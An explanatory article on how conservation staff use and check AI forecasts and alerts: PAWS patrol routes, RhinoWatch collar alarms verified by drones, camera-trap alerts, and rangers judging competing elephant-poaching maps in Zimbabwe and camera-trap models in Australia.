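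The developers supply each route's length, difficulty and elevation profile, along with the predicted chance of finding signs of people and animals, to help planners choose a route. A planner can give the steep routes to a team that climbs well. But to keep patrols hard to predict, planners would have to choose routes at random, using the probabilities the software gives, instead of always picking the easiest one.

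The patrols recorded more signs per kilometre than earlier ones in the same area:

| Patrols | Kilometres | Signs of people per kilometre | Signs of animals per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PAWS patrols | 130.1 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| PAWS routes through unexplored areas | 20.1 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| Earlier patrols for a tiger survey | 624.8 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols had a different purpose. The sample is also small. Their published averages imply only three trips and 14 days of walking in total, and patrols found about 22 signs of people on the routes through unexplored areas. The planner tends to route patrols along ridges, where people and animals both travel, so a team told to follow the ridges might have done as well without game theory.

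Patrol planners told the developers that the software's top suggestions were close to the routes they would have chosen themselves. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the software could save planning time, which seems fair. But if the software mostly suggests what the planner would have done anyway, it adds little information about where poachers are. The exploratory routes are more useful for that, but experienced planners are also most likely to object to them.

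### Leaving the path in Srepok

A precise route suits steep country, where there may be only one sensible way along a ridge. It worked less well in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, where Xu and Tambe rode on the back of rangers' motorbikes in 2019. According to Mongabay, they saw that rangers rarely kept to a single path and instead followed clues such as trampled grass, and they decided it was unrealistic for PAWS to prescribe an exact path. They also learned that teams often camped for several days, so they had the tool account for good campsites with running water.

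Recommending an area instead of a route changed what counted as an override. In Malaysia, the developers drew a band extending 50 metres to each side of the suggested route. If Srepok's rangers had received such a route, a team that followed trampled grass for 300 metres would have left the band. If the system recommends a one-kilometre cell and a campsite, the same detour probably stays within the plan. Rangers can then use fresh evidence without overriding the recommendation, and if a team does leave the cell, it is worth asking why.

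The looser recommendation also has a disadvantage, because a manager who knows only that a team reached the cell can't tell whether it searched the most likely places or followed one trail across a corner. The park still needs the team's actual track to judge how much weight to give a report of finding nothing.

In 2020 Tambe expected SMART to add the route feature in the release after the one that introduced risk maps. He also told Mongabay that rangers in Cambodia had reported finding 5 to 20 times as many snares with PAWS as without it. The published figures for the first month of the Srepok test suggest a factor of only 3 to 5.

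Laure Joanny, who studies law enforcement technology in conservation, told Mongabay she worried that rangers might see PAWS as a sign that the organisations promoting it lacked confidence in them. Letting rangers choose their own path may ease that concern, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Who sees the risk map

Parks that receive only a risk map have to plan their own patrols. As Microsoft describes PAWS, rangers may plan their own routes from the heat map, which also shows the effort needed to reach each area. But "rangers" could mean the warden who assigns the patrols or the team that walks them. If only the warden sees the map, the team can't object to its forecast.

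During the trial in Belize, the Harvard developers discussed the map with both rangers and reserve managers. Xu told SMART that PAWS was meant to give both groups insight to "augment their expertise". Elsewhere, the map may go only to managers. The African Wildlife Foundation's *How the science of tracking secures Africa's wildlife and their habitats* describes site managers using similar risk models to direct patrols. These accounts all come from organisations that make or promote the tools.

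It is hard to establish how widely parks can use PAWS today. PAWS seems to have remained available to parks that could set it up, but there is no sign that it became a standard part of SMART. When SMART 7 came out in 2021, *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation*, from SMART co-founder the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), announced a trial version called SMART Predictive Patrol Planning. SMART's own list of the main features in version 7 doesn't include it. By June 2025, SMART's developers had posted release notes for version 8 and a help page on the cloud storage that PAWS requires. In March 2026, WCS's *Patrolling LEM* still directed PAWS users to the SMART forum for support.

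Nobody seems to have announced whether the PAWS risk maps will move from SMART to EarthRanger when the two platforms merge. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025) announced the merger in October 2025. Mongabay reports that EarthRanger will take on SMART's functions and that the developers will eventually phase SMART out. They expected to begin the change before the end of 2026.

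### What SMART records about a departure

SMART doesn't seem to have published which staff see the risk scores by default. Version 7 lets a park restrict some sensitive records to selected employees, but this covers intelligence on people and other entities, not forecasts. Data managers and analysts are the main users of SMART's desktop software, according to *The rising tide of conservation technology* (Lynam, Cronin and colleagues, 2025), so they would probably see the risk map first if it appears there.

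There also seems to be no public description of SMART recording when a team departs from a PAWS recommendation. A park could identify some departures itself by comparing the recommended area with the GPS track that SMART Mobile logs as rangers walk, but staff would still need to ask the team why it departed.

SMART helps managers check patrols against their own targets. WILDLABS describes a site in Cambodia that compares patrols with monthly targets and uses the results to assess team leaders. Lynam and colleagues report that patrol teams in Zambia's Greater Kafue area receive their targets on the day they leave. By mid-2022, managers were using records from the area's 49 teams to adjust plans at monthly meetings.

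Targets like these can discourage a good override even if the rules allow it. For example, a leader who has to cover 20 cells in a month may miss the target after spending two days following tracks through one of them, even though park managers would want the tracks followed. A manager who assesses leaders this way should excuse cells that a team missed because it was following fresh signs, which again requires a record of the reason.

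### From a collar alert to a response team

A live alarm reports something that may be happening now, so staff have much less time to debate it. RhinoWatch, made by the South African company Rouxcel Technology, is a solar-assisted collar worn around a rhino's foot. According to an iAfrica article, which is an AI rewrite of a Forbes Africa story, close to 2,000 animals in more than 60 reserves now wear the company's collars. Its founder, S.P. le Roux, says the collars are designed to send only an occasional location signal unless something seems wrong.

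The collar compares each rhino's behaviour with what is normal for that animal and sends an alert by radio to EarthRanger. Stop Rhino Poaching's *Smart Collars and Rhino Conservation* gives examples of the three grades:

| Alert | Typical cause | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Rhinos fighting or chasing each other | Ecologists check for injuries |
| Amber | A rhino giving birth | Managers update population records |
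| Red | A rhino badly hurt or dead, from natural causes or poaching | Staff investigate a possible poaching incident |

The colours mix two kinds of information. Stop Rhino Poaching links them to how probable an event is or how unusual the behaviour is, while iAfrica links them to how severe the behaviour is and how closely it resembles poaching. A collar might detect a birth with near certainty, but a birth does not require an armed team. Each colour is therefore partly a forecast and partly a recommendation about urgency, and staff who read it only as a probability could misjudge both how likely an event is and how urgently to respond.

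When a collar triggers a red alert, a reserve usually sends a drone with a thermal camera before committing a response team. At Kwandwe, a private reserve in South Africa, managers use drones to investigate alerts and then decide whether to deploy security teams, according to Stop Rhino Poaching, which contributed to the project.

### How a drone can settle the disagreement

If a collar sends a red alert but a ranger at a nearby observation post has heard no shot, a manager who gives the two equal weight might put the chance of poachers at 50 per cent. It's usually better to send a drone to look than to try to work out whether the collar or the ranger is more reliable. The drone's camera doesn't depend on the collar's algorithm or the ranger's hearing, so it is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason as either.

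If the drone's camera shows armed people beside a dead rhino, that settles the disagreement. If it shows nobody, the strength of that evidence depends on how easily the drone could have missed poachers, as with an empty patrol report. In open grassland, the drone might spot poachers 80 per cent of the time when they are there, so seeing nobody would lower the chance of poachers from 50 to 17 per cent. In thick bush, where it might spot them only 40 per cent of the time, the chance would fall only to 38 per cent.

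Suppose again that missing a poacher is five times as bad as making a trip, and that a team has a 60 per cent chance of catching any poachers who are there. A trip is then worthwhile if the chance of poachers is above one in three. The manager should keep the team at base in the grassland case but send it in the other, even though the drone saw nobody in either case.

The drone can also show that the alert was right but the planned response was wrong, for example when it finds a live rhino with a broken leg, which needs a vet more than an armed team.

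### What the check costs in time

None of the published accounts of RhinoWatch gives the length of the drone check. For comparison, a different alarm, at a reserve beside Kruger National Park, sounds when anyone cuts or breaches the fence. A member of that project told National Geographic that these warnings had cut reaction times from 30 minutes to seven. If staff there spent ten minutes on a drone flight before sending anyone, they would lose nearly half of that gain.

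A short delay also makes the area where poachers could be much larger. If they walk away at five kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within about one square kilometre after seven minutes and about six square kilometres after 17 minutes.

Whether the drone check is worth the delay depends largely on what share of alerts are real. Suppose that when poachers are present, a team that leaves at once catches them 80 per cent of the time, and a team that waits for the drone catches them 60 per cent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the drone always identifies poaching correctly.

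| Cases of poaching in 100 red alerts | Team leaves at once | Drone checks first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 trips, 24 successful | 30 trips, 18 successful |
| 70 | 100 trips, 56 successful | 70 trips, 42 successful |

With 30 cases of poaching, checking saves 70 trips and loses six catches. At five units each, those catches are worth 30 units, so the reserve should check first. With 70 cases, checking saves only 30 trips and loses 14 catches, worth 70 units, so the team should leave at once. Checking first and leaving at once are equally good when half of red alerts are poaching. A reserve with only one team has more reason to check, because a team on a false alarm can't respond to a real one.

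Managers can avoid some of the delay by sending the team towards the site while the drone is in the air, then deciding only whether the team should continue or turn back. The drone may even make the team more effective, because it can follow suspects and relay their position, as a ranger explains in Xinhua's *Drones, cameras sharpen wildlife protection in Kenya's Maasai Mara* (2026). The rangers there have three patrol drones, but only one has a thermal camera. If two alarms went off on the same night, someone would have to choose which to check.

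### Alerts that arrive with a picture

Checking an alert is much quicker when it comes with its own evidence. wpsWatch, a service run by the non-profit Wildlife Protection Solutions, uses AI to analyse images from more than 3,500 connected camera traps and other surveillance systems. Users set rules for when they receive alerts, which can arrive by text message, WhatsApp or email. Sites without round-the-clock staff can have certified volunteers review the feeds remotely, with identifying details removed.

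Lynam and colleagues, several of whom work for the organisations behind wpsWatch and EarthRanger, write that analysts "ultimately decide if a response is required". A reviewer can dismiss a picture of a waving branch in seconds, whereas a drone may need many minutes to reach a rhino. But the reviewer is working from the same picture as the software, so they may make the same mistake. The picture also may not show whether a man on a path is poaching or collecting honey. To find out, staff need a second camera, a drone or someone who knows him.

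wpsWatch doesn't always wait for a person. It can automatically turn on lights, sirens or scent dispensers to keep animals away from people. That seems reasonable, since flashing a light at an empty field does little harm, while sending armed rangers after a honey collector could do a great deal. Lynam and colleagues warn that automated systems might trigger enforcement without understanding local conditions and so cause conflict.

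EarthRanger can also alert staff when a collared animal crosses a mapped boundary into a high-risk zone. Whoever draws the boundary has much influence over later decisions, because staff get no alert about an animal just outside it. If rangers believe that poachers have moved beyond the boundary, they need a way to get it changed, because overriding individual alerts won't help.

Some alarm systems send alerts to a central office and others send them straight to the field. At Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park in South Africa, cameras, sensors and smart fencing all report to an operations centre, where staff assess the threat and coordinate the response, according to Global Times' *Smart technology strengthens rhino protection at South Africa's historic reserve*. Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp alerts to flag wildlife movement, poaching as Chhattisgarh tests AI cameras* reports that officials in India's Udanti-Sitanadi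 Tiger Reserve are testing AI cameras on towers that will send WhatsApp alerts directly to forest officers and field staff. Officials haven't described a step for checking these alerts, although the reserve already has thermal drones that could be used for this. Direct alerts save time, but if five officers receive the same message, each may assume that another is dealing with it, so the reserve needs to name one person who decides.

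At sea, an ordinary observer could sometimes check a system's detections. Conkouati-Douli National Park in the Republic of Congo used to have trouble finding illegal fishing boats, partly because reports from local fishers were inconsistent. Its managers now use Skylight, which detects vessels by satellite and flags those not broadcasting their position. Lynam and colleagues say this has greatly improved detection but give no figures. Before sending the patrol boat, staff could radio a fisher near the flagged position, who may be able to confirm whether a trawler is there even if their general reports are inconsistent.

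### Fewer rhinos killed at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi

Poachers killed 198 rhinos at Hluhluwe-iMfolozi in 2024 and 63 in 2025. The park had begun investing more in technology in 2024, but it also reorganised its anti-poaching units, coordinated its resources better and removed the horns of more rhinos, which gives poachers less reason to kill them. Its rhino protection adviser credits all these measures together. The totals don't show how much the alarms and the operations centre contributed, or whether it helped to have staff assess each alarm first.

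Poachers killed 420 rhinos in South Africa in 2024 and 352 in 2025, but the number killed outside Hluhluwe-iMfolozi rose from 222 to 289. Some poachers may have moved to easier targets, or poaching elsewhere may have risen for unrelated reasons.

Reserves could test whether checking improves results by randomly choosing between sending a team at once and waiting for the drone, leaving out alerts where the right response was obvious. They would have to pool their results, because if one collared animal in 20 set off a red alert each year, the more than 60 reserves would have about 100 alerts between them, or fewer than two each.

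Even without a trial, a reserve could record when each alert arrived, what the drone saw, who decided and what the team found. Someone should also visit the site later whenever the drone saw nobody and the team stayed at base. Without these visits, the reserve will count its false alarms accurately but may never discover the real incidents it dismissed.

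## How rangers judge competing poaching maps

A map of where poachers killed elephants over nearly two decades is much harder to check than an ignored alarm, which a reserve can investigate by sending someone to the site the next day. Researchers in Zimbabwe's Zambezi Valley had several such maps that disagreed, so they asked rangers which ones made sense. The rangers' answers improved the models but don't prove that the final map is right, because much of what rangers know about poaching comes from the same patrols that supplied the data.

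### Several maps from 201 carcasses

The study *Rangers and modellers collaborate to build and evaluate spatial models* (Kuiper, Kavhu and colleagues, 2020), led by the ecologist Timothy Kuiper, uses the carcasses of 201 poached elephants that patrols found from 2000 to 2017. The researchers explain in The Conversation that the carcasses were in Chewore Safari Area, and that rangers could find them only where they had patrolled. The researchers therefore ran several versions of the model using the same carcass data, each correcting differently for where patrols had gone.

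Kuiper reports in *Maximising ranger-collected data on elephant poaching*, a summary of his doctoral research, that these choices made the corrected results very different from the uncorrected ones.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose poachers kill 20 elephants near water and 20 in a dry area of the same size. Rangers patrol near water five times as much, so they find ten carcasses there and only two in the dry area. If finds rise in proportion to patrolling, the map depends on how much patrolling the researchers think took place in each area:

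| Assumed patrolling near water | Resulting map |
|---|---|
| Same as in the dry area (no correction) | Water is five times as dangerous |
| Five times as much | Both areas are equally dangerous |
| Ten times as much | The dry area is twice as dangerous |

Only the middle map is right, but the 12 carcasses alone don't show this. Researchers also need to know where the patrols went, and patrol records in the Zambezi Valley were poor. *Ranger perceptions of, and engagement with, monitoring of elephant poaching* (Kuiper, Massé and colleagues, 2020) describes handwritten patrol reports with inconsistent GPS positions, and some patrols left no record.

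### How rangers shaped the models

Before building the models, the researchers interviewed several rangers and managers individually about how poachers, elephants and rangers behave. They used the answers to decide which factors to include, such as the distance to water or to community land, and which corrections to try.

After running the models, the researchers returned to Chewore and held two focus groups of seven or eight rangers each. They showed the rangers graphs of the main predictions and asked what they thought. Some versions made no sense to the rangers, and the researchers realised that one of their corrections rested on poor assumptions.

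The researchers settled on a corrected version with help from rangers and managers. In it, poaching was most likely near permanent water, which matched what rangers had told them, that poachers go where the animals are and elephants stay close to water. Most other features, including tree cover and the distance to community land, predicted little.

The article in The Conversation calls the discussion lively but reports only its outcome, not whether most of the rangers objected to the same results or a few persuaded the rest. The researchers kept the right to decide which model to use, so the rangers could explain why a result looked wrong but couldn't reject it themselves.

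Rangers are well placed to judge a correction because it is a claim about their own movements. If a correction assumes that patrols become rarer farther from the ranger station, rangers in the Zambezi Valley could point out that a vehicle often drops four of them in a distant part of the park, where they camp for a week and patrol up to ten kilometres from camp. In the made-up example, a ranger could give the researchers the ratio they need by telling them that teams spend about one week in six in the dry area. The developers of PAWS learned something similar about rangers' movements by riding with them in Srepok.

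Even a good map of past poaching may not help much with the next patrol. Rangers in Chewore already patrol near waterholes, and the hotspots moved over the years. The researchers acknowledge that guessing which waterhole poachers will target next is a gamble.

### Why agreement may not be confirmation

Rangers are not fully independent judges of where poaching happens, because what they see depends on where they are sent. In the Zambezi Valley, supervisors choose patrol areas partly by where they expect illegal activity and where there is water, which the rangers may need themselves. If a team then finds carcasses near water, the finds go into both the database and the rangers' memories.

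In the made-up example, the rangers would remember ten carcasses near water and two in the dry area. If researchers asked them which of the three maps looked right, they might well choose the uncorrected one. Their choice would rest on the same 12 carcasses as the map, so researchers who took it as support from a second source would be counting those carcasses twice.

Rangers may also have reasons to keep searching where they expect to find something. One told Kuiper and colleagues that supervisors might suspect a team of sleeping instead of patrolling if it came back with no results. A team worried about this will probably choose a waterhole where it has found carcasses before over a dry ridge where it has never found any.

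Some signs suggest that the problem was not severe in Chewore. The rangers helped choose a corrected model, so they don't seem to have simply picked the one closest to the raw finds. They also see live elephants near water, which is evidence of where poachers would want to go even if nobody had ever found a carcass. In the blind tests, rangers walked farther in high-risk cells without knowing the labels, possibly because they recognised good poaching country.

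Kuiper also simulated patrols with "virtual rangers", because there was no independent record of how much poaching had taken place. Contrary to his expectation, sending them back to places with earlier finds didn't distort the map, because poaching in the area was quite spread out. Keeping patrols close to the main ranger stations made the map less accurate. The simulations are only partly reassuring, since Kuiper based them on the real patrol records. If those records miss a cluster of poaching in a remote valley, the simulated poaching may be too evenly spread.

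Rangers' memories also cover a shorter period than the carcass records. In 2018, Kuiper and colleagues interviewed rangers at two stations in Chewore. The nine they interviewed at one of these, Mkanga, had worked there for an average of 4.2 years, so few of them could have seen where poachers were active in 2005.

Group discussions can make judgements look more independent than they are. The interviews revealed strong deference to authority, and most rangers considered it inappropriate to question a supervisor. If the most senior person in a focus group speaks first, agreement among seven people may reflect only that person's opinion. The rangers seem to have deferred less to the researchers, since they were willing to say that some of the results made no sense.

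Occasionally, a ranger may have a reason to mislead. *Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk* (Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues, 2025) examines poaching from 2011 to 2021 in Sabi Sand, a private reserve in South Africa. Poachers were more likely to kill rhinos near ranger camps. The carcass locations alone wouldn't prove collusion, but the researchers think some rangers were helping criminal syndicates, partly because of evidence from internal investigations. A ranger who was involved would have good reason to dismiss a map that showed a hotspot beside the camp.

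### A check that doesn't depend on patrols

To check whether the rangers and the map are both right, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on where patrols go. They could count carcasses from the air along evenly spaced lines. Suppose an aircraft crew can spot 60 per cent of carcasses in either area of the made-up example. If poachers killed 20 elephants in each, the crew would find about 12 near water and 12 in the dry area, and the uncorrected map would clearly be wrong.

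But if poachers had killed 20 animals near water and four in the dry area, rangers who found half the carcasses in each area would again find ten and two. The crew would find about 12 and two. Someone who knows only what the patrols found can't tell which of the two possibilities is true.

An aerial count can miss carcasses hidden by trees and include elephants that died naturally. Elephants also die naturally near water, according to *Proximity to water shapes the distribution of natural elephant mortality*, a study of Hwange National Park in Zimbabwe. Suppose that, besides the 20 poached elephants in each area, 15 had died naturally near water and three in the dry area. The crew would find about 21 carcasses near water and 14 in the dry area. Poaching would then appear 50 per cent higher near water, although it was equal in both areas. Someone would have to visit the carcasses, or a random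 sample of them, to establish how the elephants died.

The ages of carcasses can also help show how much patrols miss. Kuiper and colleagues report that rangers at Sabi Sand had never found a rhino carcass more than about a month old. If patrols often missed carcasses, they should eventually find some old ones, so the researchers estimate that rangers find 95 to 100 per cent within a month. A map based on such a complete record depends much less on where patrols go. There too, rhino carcasses were more likely near pumped water. This gives some independent support to the Chewore rangers' reasoning, although it comes from a different species in a much more heavily patrolled reserve.

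Researchers could test rangers' judgement by choosing 20 areas where two maps disagree, including many that patrols seldom visit. Before anyone searched these areas, each ranger would say privately which map was right in each one and why, and researchers would record the answers. Private interviews are practical even across a large region. For *Estimating an Elephant Population Size Through Local Ecological Knowledge*, researchers interviewed 34 game guards individually in eight Namibian conservancies.

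Survey teams could then search all 20 areas with equal effort. If most rangers had chosen the right map in 15 of them, this would be good evidence of skill, because guessing would produce a result at least that good only about 2 per cent of the time. The researchers should count areas rather than rangers, because rangers who attended the same briefings and agree about one valley don't provide separate tests.

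### Why people trust or reject a map

Interviews are much better evidence of why people accept or reject a map than of whether they are right to. One supervisor told Kuiper and colleagues, "Graph or no graph, I know my area." This is good evidence that a graph alone won't change that supervisor's patrols, but we can't use it to judge where the poachers are.

A manager may also ignore a map without thinking it wrong. Kuiper interviewed nine park managers and found that they used patrol data to plan the next patrol but didn't analyse longer-term trends. They didn't see how such analysis would solve their problems, and they found intuition and experience more familiar and dependable. A map that answered a question they already had might persuade them more than a more accurate one would.

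The rangers had little chance to learn how reliable the maps or their own hunches were. They said they got minimal feedback on how supervisors used their data, and one had received none since 2014. About half said more feedback would make them collect data more carefully, while the rest would carry on anyway out of duty. A park that wants rangers to judge maps well should probably show them what patrols later found in the disputed places.

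No survey of rangers' trust in poaching forecasts seems to have appeared between 2024 and 2026. The closest recent work is about other monitoring technology. *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent* describes conversations with people living near forests where researchers planned to install sound recorders. People asked whether the devices would record their conversations and whether they would get into trouble with forest guards. Some wanted the community to operate the recorders itself.

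They worried about what someone might do with the data, not whether the data were accurate. Rangers in the Zambezi Valley similarly thought, when SMART arrived, that managers wanted to track their movements. A fellow ranger who ran the system said they began to accept it after he explained what the data were for. A survey that asked rangers only whether they "trust the model" would not distinguish this suspicion from doubts about the forecast.

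### Who decides at Warddeken

The Warddeken rangers in northern Australia had more control over how they used AI. According to KKT's *Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area*, the programme to help small mammals recover there began in 2017 at the request of the Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people with rights and responsibilities for the land. Cameras at up to 60 sites record the animals, and rangers combine the results with local knowledge to decide how to burn and manage the land.

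The rangers' organisation also helped carry out the 2026 research on using MegaDetector to sort the photographs. Morse (2026) reports in *Indigenous rangers play key role in critical wildlife monitoring* that this followed extensive consultation about safeguards. Suzanna Nabulwad, a senior ranger, said it was important to talk to elders about using technology the right way. NESP Landscapes (2024), an Australian research programme, reports that at earlier digital workshops for women rangers, including a group from Warddeken, all major decisions went to Elder women for approval.

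MegaDetector detects animals but doesn't identify their species, so people still do that. Average data processing time fell from 52.6 to 41.8 hours a fortnight. Rangers put more effort into identifying species and used some of the time saved to document local languages and make posters, newsletters and videos. Cara Penton, an ecologist who works with the rangers, calls the results "strong data" because people helped to collect, check and process them. She says it is up to the rangers how they use the data to make decisions about their land.

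A person can quickly reject a picture of moving grass that MegaDetector keeps. But if it removes a picture of an animal by mistake, the animal stays unseen, like the carcasses in Chewore that no patrol found. Neither Morse nor Eco News gives an error rate or mentions a check on the removed images.

If rangers checked a random sample of 1,000 removed images and found no animals, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of all the removed images contained one. That could still be more than 2,000 images. This would hardly matter for a common wallaby, but missing a few pictures of the northern quoll, one of the programme's priority species, could mean overlooking a small population. Rangers could therefore also check the removed images from sites where they expected quolls but the system had found none.

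Another group of Australian rangers disagreed with a statistical model's estimate of the number of wiliji, a kind of rock-wallaby, in the Erskine Range. According to a factsheet from the TSR Hub, a research programme on threatened species, the model used camera-trap photographs to estimate that 169 lived there in 2018, or about ten per square kilometre. The rangers thought this was too high, so they placed cameras closer together to get a more accurate estimate.

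That response was sensible because it treated the rangers' doubt as a reason to collect more data, but it may not settle the question. The method works without telling individual wallabies apart, so it relies on assumptions about how they move between cameras. If those assumptions are wrong, more cameras could produce a more precise estimate that is still too high. A separate method, such as identifying individuals from DNA in their droppings, would be a better test of whether the rangers were right.
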